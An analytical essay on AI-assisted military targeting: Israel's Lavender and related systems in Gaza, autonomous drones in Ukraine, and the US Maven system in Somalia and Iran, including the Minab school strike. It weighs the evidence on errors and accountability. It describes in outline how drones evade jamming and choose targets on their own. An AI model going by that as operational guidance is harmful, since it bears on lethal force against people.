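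Investigators also don't see a random sample of errors. An air force notices when an aircraft fails to return, and an airline knows who was on board. Ahmadi's family lived in Kabul, where reporters could reach them, but a mistaken strike on a remote village may never lead to an inquiry.

Near misses are even harder to count. On 8 June 1988, less than a month before the Vincennes fired, the American warship Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. Dubai's air traffic controllers filed a formal protest, which may be why Fogarty's team had a record of it.

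## Reporting from Gaza and Ukraine

Admiral Fogarty had the Vincennes's tapes and could question its crew. People outside the armed forces have less evidence of how software affects strikes in Gaza and Ukraine. They rely mostly on officers who talk to reporters anonymously, official statements, and pieces of crashed drones.

### From surveillance data to a bombed house

Most public knowledge of Israel's targeting software in Gaza comes from +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call, as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) presents the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. All six served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and were directly involved with AI that generated targets.

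They and earlier sources described three systems. Lavender rates people, the Gospel lists buildings, and Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a marked person enters a certain place, often the family home. By the officers' account, a strike on a suspected junior militant in the early weeks of the war went roughly like this:

1. Lavender took surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and compared each person with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
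2. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. The army set the rating above which a person became a potential target.
4. An officer checked the name, often only by making sure that the voice on the phone was a man's.
5. Where's Daddy? tracked the man and signalled when he came home.
6. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a ceiling, and the air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb.

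The rating method is partly public. In a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool for finding new terrorists. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabeled learning. An army can use this method when it has a list of people it believes are militants but no list of people it knows are not militants.

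Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on unsubstantiated guesswork. That seems too harsh a verdict on the method, which can work when the known cases resemble the unknown ones, but there is reason to doubt that they did here. Lavender was supposed to find junior operatives, and a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. If the known militants were mostly more senior, the program was trained largely on the behavior of commanders and then used to identify foot soldiers.

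The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. B. described a similar error, common with Where's Daddy?, in which the target had given his phone to his son or an older brother and the bomb hit whichever house the phone was in. On several occasions, a bomb hit a house while the target was out, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was home.

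Less is known about the Gospel, but Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same kind of learning. The buildings it lists reportedly include military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Intelligence analysts quoted in the press say the army attacks power targets, which are civilian structures, to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. Greater accuracy would not protect the people in a power target, because the software would have correctly identified a building the army wanted to attack.

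### Who gave which number

The best-known figures about Lavender come from different officers and describe narrower things than the headlines suggest.

| Figure | Who gave it to +972 Magazine | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked | Four officers | The peak number, which changed with the threshold |
| About 10% errors | Officers describing an internal check | A sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected |
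| About 20 seconds per name | B. | His own check that the target was a man, before a separate look at civilian harm |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths | Two officers | The most the army allowed for one junior militant in the first weeks |
| Over 100 civilian deaths | The same two officers | What the army allowed on several occasions for one battalion or brigade commander |

McKernan and Davies (2024) also reported in the Guardian article *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* that the database had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets. But +972 Magazine had shared its accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

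The checkers drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected, so the error rate means that about one listed person in ten was wrongly listed. By contrast, a program that is "90 percent accurate" across a whole population could still list mostly civilians. The sample does not establish how many of the 37,000 were wrongly listed. The officers dated the check to about two weeks into the war, and B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which probably raised the share of wrong names.

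It's also unclear what counted as a correct identification. The check reportedly measured "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. If the checkers used the same broad definition, they could have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification.

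Procedure may explain B.'s 20-second checks better than haste does. He said he did dozens of them a day, and even 60 would take only 20 minutes. He surely had other work, but on these numbers he could have spent several minutes on each name. He didn't because the army no longer asked him to, and he said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The testimony is worth taking seriously partly because some of the officers defended the practice, so they had less motive to exaggerate how careless it was. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought the army was right to save its time for senior commanders and accept some mistaken attacks on the rest. Still, six officers can't speak for the whole army, and readers have to rely on the reporters' judgment of who the officers were and what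 they had seen.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told +972 Magazine that they do not use AI to incriminate people, that the tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. They also denied that a kill list existed. They told the Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

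*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) summarises an account by two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, of the checks that are supposed to follow the software's recommendations. In their account, the software contributes only at a very preliminary stage. Its recommendations then go to a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them more carefully. Mimran says that the lawyers and the commander sometimes reject a target and send it back.

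Elliott, a war crimes researcher and former Australian infantryman, thinks the two accounts can be reconciled. He believes the IDF is describing how it designed the tools and how the process should work, while the officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of a war that began with a massacre. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

This explains much of the conflict between the two accounts, but not all of it. The officers said the army had authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. The IDF says its directives require an independent examination. The two accounts contradict each other about what the rule was, at least for those weeks, and not just about whether people followed it. The written orders from October 2023 could settle the matter if anyone published them.

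Elliott also tests the official account against the IDF's own figures. The air force announced that it had struck 800 targets after 20 hours of bombing and 3,600 after 100 hours, an average of 36 an hour. Based on an estimate by Mimran, Elliott guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were working on targets at any one time, and he finds it implausible that so few could have reviewed them diligently. But at that rate, each of ten lawyers would have nearly 17 minutes per target, which would be hard to sustain but is far longer than 20 seconds. Elliott's guess could be far off, since the IDF does not publish the number of lawyers.

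A former military lawyer replied to Elliott with a different objection, that having a lawyer review every file is a best practice but not always possible in a large war. He holds this view even though, by his own account, he had taken part in thousands of reviews and some of his concerns had prevented mistakes that would have killed civilians. He also warned against treating unnamed sources' accounts as established fact. That warning is fair, but it also applies to unsupported official assurances.

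Elliott and the lawyer disagree about another program, Fire Factory, which Mimran and Dahan describe as combining target development with the choice of weapon. Elliott considers this dangerous because it weakens the separation between the staff who establish what a target is and the staff who want to strike it. The lawyer answers that these staffs work side by side for good reasons, and that separating them would increase civilian harm. Neither offers figures, but the earlier arithmetic on reviewers gives Elliott some support, because a second check by people with the same information and the same goal adds little.

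### Deference or permissive rules

The testimony could mean that officers deferred to a machine, or that the army adopted permissive rules and the machine applied them.

The case for the second is strong, because people made nearly all the choices that decided how many civilians would die. According to the officers, the army decided that every member of Hamas's armed wing was a target for assassination, whatever his rank. It preferred to attack men at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easiest to find there. It allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking militant, where it had previously allowed none. It also saved its precision bombs for more important people.

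To see how much these choices matter, suppose the army bombs the homes of 100 men on the list, ten of whom are civilians, and each bomb also kills five bystanders, well under the ceiling. The attacks kill 510 civilians. If Lavender had made no mistakes, the army would have bombed 90 homes and spared 60 of those civilians: the ten men and the 50 bystanders who died with them. If the army had kept its old rule and left the homes alone, it would have spared all 510.

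The timing supports the same conclusion. The IDF counted 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues. The first hundred hours accounted for 3,600 of them, or 36 an hour, which leaves about 15 an hour for the rest of the period. So the bombing was fastest before the army, by the officers' account, gave blanket approval to Lavender's lists. The totals include every kind of target, though, so attacks on people Lavender had marked may have increased while the overall rate fell. The army had also prepared many of the early targets before the war, perhaps using the Gospel.

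Automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, may have played only a small part. The experiments with Israeli personnel found no such bias, and an officer who treats a list as an order because his superiors told him to isn't showing it.

But the army could not have applied the permissive rules without software like Lavender. Under the old procedure, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior operative, find his address and learn when he was at home. The army could do that for a few dozen commanders, but not for the tens of thousands of junior men it had decided to hunt, whose names it didn't know. A fixed threshold also gave commanders a quick way to get more targets. B. recalled superiors shouting for more, and said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

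B. added that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." If he is right, the software affected his willingness to approve attacks as well as the supply of targets. No rule explains that effect on his willingness, and one officer's remark is weak evidence for it.

### What has other support, and what stays secret

Sources other than the six officers support parts of the account. In his lecture, the Unit 8200 official said that the unit ranks its results and sets a threshold, and that people make the final decisions. He also said that the tool had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. Articles on the IDF's website in 2020 and 2023 described a program that closely resembles the Gospel, and the 2023 article used that name. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy?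 reportedly does, but could not confirm how it works.

In May 2024 Human Rights Watch also found data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of a website about evacuations. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave each block's population, the number of attacks on it and the surnames of its largest families. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but it resembles press descriptions of a system for monitoring evacuations and planning operations. If staff used the data to estimate civilian deaths, they were relying on where people had lived about a decade earlier. That would fit the officers' complaint that automated software miscounted the people in each house.

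No comparable material supports the figures of 37,000 names, 10 percent and 20 seconds. Human Rights Watch says it has not been possible to document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. Someone at a bombed house in Gaza cannot tell whether Lavender marked a man who lived there, what rating he had or who approved the attack. The thresholds, the training data and the results of the accuracy check are secret.

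### Why drones in Ukraine choose their own targets

Israel's air force could wait for a targeted man to come home, but in Ukraine both armies fight with small drones whose pilots may lose contact at any moment. A pilot who flies by radio has to send commands to the drone and receive its video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and it works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from the pilot.

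Armies have several ways around jamming. A pilot can steer through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, but the cable limits its range. An operator can program the target's coordinates before launch, but the target may move, and jammers can also block satellite navigation. The drone can also carry a camera and a computer that recognises objects. Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia computer of this kind in an upgraded Russian Shahed attack drone, and UNITED24 Media reports that it may let the drone hit targets where GPS doesn't work.

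Until recently, both sides used such computers at scale only for the last part of the flight. The pilot picks a truck on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if the signal fails. This works only if the pilot sees the truck before losing the picture. If jamming cuts the picture earlier, someone has to choose the target before launch or leave the choice to the drone. Drones that need no pilot also put fewer of the army's own people at risk, because pilots have become prime targets.

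People who launch such a drone can still decide where it goes, when it takes off and what kinds of object it will attack. Narrower choices give them more control. A drone that searches for tanks along one road for ten minutes is unlikely to encounter anything unexpected. If the same drone searches a town for an hour, it may come across a museum's tank or a crew trying to surrender, and nobody can call it back.

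### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported the regional governor's first count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

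Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that no pilot had flown the drone. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that Russian operators had programmed it to fly to that particular station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks. They based this on several observations, some more informative than others.

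The drones that hit the city had no antennas, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that none of the roughly six in the group was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was controlling them by radio. It doesn't show that the drones chose anything, because drones flying to fixed coordinates don't need antennas either.

The drones also had video cameras and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs and said it does not sell the product in Russia, though resellers do. These parts could recognise a propane tank, but they could equally keep the drone on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The examiners found such pictures on the computer.

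The strongest evidence is the drone's code, which officials could read because the computer was not encrypted. They said it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. This is the only finding that distinguishes a drone that selects targets from one that only navigates by camera, and it comes from Ukrainian officials, who are not neutral. Reporters saw the remains of two other drones, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people.

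Even if every inference is right, the software may not have selected a target that day. Kramer writes that the drone crashed into a wall while navigating towards the station, and The Insider says that it failed to get around a building. On this account, the software failed at navigation and did not misidentify Bubynets or select her as a target. A pilot with a working video feed might have avoided the crash.

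People had also chosen the petrol station as a target. Local air-defence officials said that Russia had been aiming at military recruitment centres and at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, which they described as civilian objects. If this station was a civilian object, the attack was already unlawful when the operators programmed the route, and better recognition of propane tanks would only have made it more effective. But the lack of a pilot did matter, because nobody could see who was at the station that afternoon and turn the drone away.

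Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Others repeated the story with varying confidence. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) presented it as what experts believe. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, called the attack one of the first "confirmed" cases of lethal force without real-time human oversight. The entry is based on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

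### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had tested ten quadcopters in an autonomous mode near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar two years earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account. The quadcopters flew to the front with no video and no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Ukrainian crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

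If this happened, the people who launched the drones had far less control than the Russians had at Zaporizhzhia. They chose a time and a stretch of the front, but put almost no limit on the type of target. By Kokhanovskyy's description, the drones would have attacked a medic or a wounded man.

The evidence is weak, however. Nobody watched the attacks, so the deaths were inferred from what later flights found. That part of the front was full of artillery and other drones that could have killed the same soldiers. The source makes drones for a living, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. He therefore has a commercial reason to claim success, but he also had a reason to stay silent, because he was describing something his country's rules now prohibit.

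Small Wars Journal qualified the claim with "if true". Tom's Hardware called the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI had killed people at its sole discretion, though that evidence may still be weak. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), another AI-generated entry, presented the same claim as the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing human deaths in combat.

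The result was also modest for a weapon that supposedly kills everything, since ten drones apparently hit only two or three targets. One academic consulted by New Scientist took this as evidence that drones fight better with people in the loop. But a single test is weak support for that conclusion, particularly without knowing how many Russians were there.

Ukraine has continued its experiments, and Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, said that its forces were testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza reports no known deaths from these test attacks.

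### What outsiders can see in each war

Some of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, so Ukrainian examiners could read their software and learn what kinds of target it was programmed to find. No outsider has been able to do this with Lavender, because it stays on Israeli computers. Bomb fragments found in Gaza can be used to identify the bomb, but not to determine why it was dropped.

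In the reporting from Gaza, officers from the attacking side explained their orders and could say who lowered the threshold and why. The reporting on Zaporizhzhia has no such sources. The examiners could find references to propane tanks in the Russian code, but they could not learn who put them there, how often the program had failed in testing, or why Russia was trying it out on petrol stations.

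Outsiders know even less about the software that helps Ukrainian staffs choose targets, and most of what they know comes from publicity. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite reports that up to 95 percent of Ukrainian gunners use Kropyva, an app that sends a target's coordinates to the nearest artillery battery. Fedorov announced that an intelligence program called Griselda delivers information in 28 seconds. These figures measure how widely the software is used and how fast it works, but an error rate would be more useful. The only one reported from either war is the 10 percent that Israeli officers gave to +972 Magazine.

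Reporting of this kind can establish that a tool exists and, if enough witnesses agree, that officers sometimes used it in a certain way. It is much worse at showing how often something happened. B. could describe how he approved names, but not how many wrong names other officers stopped, or how many men the army would have bombed anyway on an informant's word. Answering those questions would require the army's own list of approved and rejected targets, matched with later evidence of who those people were.

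## The Maven system in Somalia and Iran

Nobody outside the Israeli army can compare the targets it approved with what later became known about them. Outsiders have a little more information about American strikes in Somalia and Iran, where American forces used Maven. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian deaths from airstrikes, has counted American strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. In Iran, a school was bombed, and officials have told reporters what a Pentagon inquiry found about the bombing.

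### What Maven combines and recommends

Google left Project Maven, the programme to label objects in drone video, in 2018 after protests over the company's role in targeting. Palantir took over, as Shabibi recounts in *Maven's dawn* (2026). Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that the colonel who drove the project wanted a shared digital map of the battlefield with AI built in, an idea that divided his team.

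That map became the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Military Times, the system puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It also classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly ranks the targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike.

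Accounts differ on how much the software contributed to the war with Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, says the software generated hundreds of sets of coordinates. Neither figure shows how many targets were new. American staffs had kept files on many Iranian sites for years, including the one in Minab. Ranking a known site is a much smaller task than finding an unknown one.

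The legal drafts deserve more attention than they have received. A lawyer who starts from a text arguing that a strike is lawful may find it harder to conclude that it is unlawful than one who starts from the evidence. The legal reasoning in a draft can also be sound even if it relies on a false description of the building.

People approve the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM, the headquarters for the Middle East), said that AI helps his staff process information and that humans keep the final say over what to attack and when. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 after it refused to drop its restrictions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) cites reports that the military kept using Claude in Iran. Also in March,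 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, an official long-term programme, and told all the services to adopt it by September.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known claim for Maven's efficiency comes from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of the project. According to Airwars, he said that a 20-person targeting team at Fort Bragg using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

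Airwars doesn't report how Whitworth measured performance. He was probably counting the targets a team can process in a given time, since the other claims for Maven are about speed. He also said the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". If a team of 20 had to confirm all of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Neither claim includes an error rate.

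Computers, satellites and communications all improved after 2003, so Maven doesn't account for the whole difference. The team of 20 can also process a building quickly because analysts elsewhere have already recorded what it is, and the comparison leaves those analysts out. If they fall behind, the team will be working from outdated records, even though Maven helps it work faster.

If both teams had to prepare 1,000 targets, the 2003 cell would have had two people for each target, while the new team would have one person for every 50. This saves a great deal of labour, but far fewer people look at each building, so there is less chance that one of them knows something about it that isn't in the file.

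### Somalia before and after December 2017

On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, published an analysis of the period when Maven arrived in Somalia. Shabibi (2026) argued in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at the Baledogle air base to December 2017, so the analysis compares the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog's summary of the article, gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

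| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike, which one or two disastrous attacks could explain.

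The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also weaker evidence of a change in risk than it seems. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

Several other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would harm no civilians. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Intercept (2019) had already reported that attacks at least tripled under Trump and blamed the looser rules for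 mistakes.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of the other changes. It can't isolate the effect of the new rules either, because the "before" period includes some months under them. It would be better to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A monthly count of civilian deaths might help a little. If deaths jumped when the rules changed and not again in December 2017, the rules would be the likelier cause.

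It isn't clear how much the software did in those two years. Operators in Somalia switched off the early version with the flickering boxes, so it can't have caused many strikes. But as Shabibi also points out, the rise in strikes is what Maven's sponsors wanted, since they built the system to find more targets and speed up attacks.

So he is right that there is no evidence of reduced harm, but the headline suggests that Maven increased harm, which the figures can't show. Bot Mutiny reports his own caution that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of strikes is "nigh impossible".

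Palantir answered his questions with a general statement that Maven's technology is critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians during them. The article carries no response from the Pentagon. But US Africa Command had disputed Airwars' counts long before. According to The Intercept (2020), the command said that more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child who died near El Buur in April 2018. The War Horse, which covers the American military, later reported that the command had admitted to four, having added a father and his 20-day-old baby.

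All four deaths in the command's count occurred in the two years after Maven's arrival, a period for which Airwars counted at least 79. The true number may be between the two, because Airwars relies partly on local reports and it can be hard to tell afterwards whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. But the command's figure is difficult to believe, because its own internal documents recorded seven reports in the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians were killed or wounded.

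The gap matters for correcting the system as well as for assigning blame. If the command accepted only four deaths as mistakes, it could give Maven's engineers almost nothing to learn from. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Mistakes there were no less dangerous for Somali civilians, though Manson writes that the operational risks were lower.

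### Finding out which strikes used it

One strike in which Maven's role is known can be more informative than 217 in which it is unknown. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he was on his way home from work at an olive press.

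The software correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine whether the men inside had been pressing olives. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. By his account, better detection led to the deaths, because people who would otherwise have overlooked the vehicle had to decide within moments what it was.

In the other case, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian death, but the military couldn't say whether Maven had been involved. Airwars identified the dead man as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had been standing near a parked car.

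A CENTCOM spokesperson told Airwars that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI played any part. The spokesperson then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. These statements could both be true if the investigation never checked for AI, though Airwars calls them contradictory. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian deaths and found that they examine whether civilians were harmed, but not the technology used to choose the target.

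This is a problem for the argument that software is easier to inspect than people. Maven may well have logged everything it showed the staff that night, but someone has to connect the log to the strike, and the command apparently couldn't. Whitworth's agency has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products, which could help if the label stays attached through to the strike file.

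### How the school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with at least one Tomahawk cruise missile while children were in class. Most of what the public knows about how this happened comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times. The New Indian Express summarises Bloomberg's account, and The Decoder summarises the Los Angeles Times account.

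The building once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's ideological army, and American databases classified the site as military. Amnesty International's study of satellite images found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Separate entrances, a playground and sports markings also became visible years before the attack. The school had a website and posted on social media.

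In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the official database from which staffs develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the system's deficiencies in 2020. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody changed the entry.

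Early in 2026, talks with Iran collapsed and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. CENTCOM drew up coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The New York Times reported, according to The Decoder, that the imagery was seven years old. Maven brought the information together and helped rank the targets.

An old picture can't be the whole explanation, though. The wall was up by 2016, and the analyst noticed the changes in 2019, so a picture from about that year should have shown at least some of them. Either nobody looked at it closely, or the people who did took the playground for part of a naval base because the file listed the site as one.

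The target then went through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Investigators reportedly found that confidence that the target was military stayed high at every stage. The reviewers apparently all started from the same entry, so each further approval added little protection.

One check that might have worked differently is target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine in which staff retest the underlying intelligence. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If CENTCOM did skip it, the Pentagon could make it compulsory, but if the school passed vetting, making the same procedure compulsory would probably not change the result.

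The other check was CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team looked at the Minab site before the strike. With over 1,000 targets to cover, a full team might have missed the site too, but its members would at least have been looking for schools.

### What the pace explains

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, but the reviews had taken place over the preceding days.

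Spending five minutes looking at a recent picture of each of 1,000 targets would have taken about 83 hours, which ten analysts could finish in one long day. This rough estimate assumes that recent pictures existed and that the analysts had no other work, but it suggests that the planners had time for this simple check if somebody had told them to make it.

The pace also mattered because a force that attacks 1,000 targets a day will hit about one wrong target every day, even if 99.9 percent of its targeting decisions are right. The true error rate is unknown, and the school was not the only reported mistake. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* quotes an advocacy group's policy director about a deadly strike on a sports hall a few hours later.

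### The dead

Sources give different counts of the dead. Iran's Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* calls the strike a massacre in its headline and quotes a breakdown by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who introduced articles of impeachment against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. WBOI's interview *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) covers Drop Site News's reporting, which drew on teachers, parents and rescuers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says the attack killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

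| Reported by | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Military Times, from UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| WBOI, from Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |
| Mehr News Agency, from Massie | At least 156, or 170 in some reports | At least 120 pupils |
| The Straits Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| The Decoder, from the Los Angeles Times | No total | About 120 |

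Besides the pupils, Massie's list includes 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Without the unborn child, the total would be 155. Choices such as whether to count an unborn child can lead to small differences between totals.

### Two inquiries

The United States at first denied striking the area, and Trump said without evidence that Iran had done it. A preliminary military inquiry in March found that American forces were responsible. In June Trump told reporters, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." Drop Site's Jeremy Scahill said in the WBOI interview that the government had announced no compensation for the families.

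The full Pentagon inquiry began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report, says investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October, people familiar with the matter said Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House and Senate have both drafted clauses in the annual defence bill to force the report's release. Mehr's article on the impeachment effort still describes the Pentagon as investigating.

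According to Mehr, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the attacks on the school and a sports complex, and that the attacks amounted to war crimes. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would need for a conviction, and the wording comes from Mehr, a partisan source.

The mission's finding and the leaks from the Pentagon don't necessarily conflict. Officials say the staff believed they were attacking a military site, but an honest mistake can still be unlawful if the attackers failed to take feasible steps to verify the target. Here those steps included looking at a wall and a website. Whether the attack was also a crime depends largely on what particular people knew or chose not to check. The Pentagon's files would help to settle that, which is a good reason to publish as much of them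 as possible.

### People or software

Former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had fed Maven stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times much the same, though he had no inside knowledge. Many of the facts support this view. People made the entry, failed to correct it and approved the strike, and no image classifier mistook the school for a barracks. Stale data was also a problem before Maven was involved. In the mid-2010s, target data for Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

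Palantir likewise denies that its software was at fault. It says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence against its software in this case.

But investigators also reportedly found that over-reliance on AI contributed. Some staff expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated intelligence about a target. If so, they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would be a form of automation bias in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert.

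Palantir didn't think that checking the data was its job, but some of the staff using its product thought that the product was doing it. Either group could have cleared up the misunderstanding by asking the other one question. Maven's design may have encouraged the misunderstanding, because a system that gathers many sources on one screen looks as if it has compared them.

All these accounts come from people with something to protect. Officers may prefer to blame a program, and former officials may want to defend a system they helped to build. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped found Project Maven and led it, blames the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

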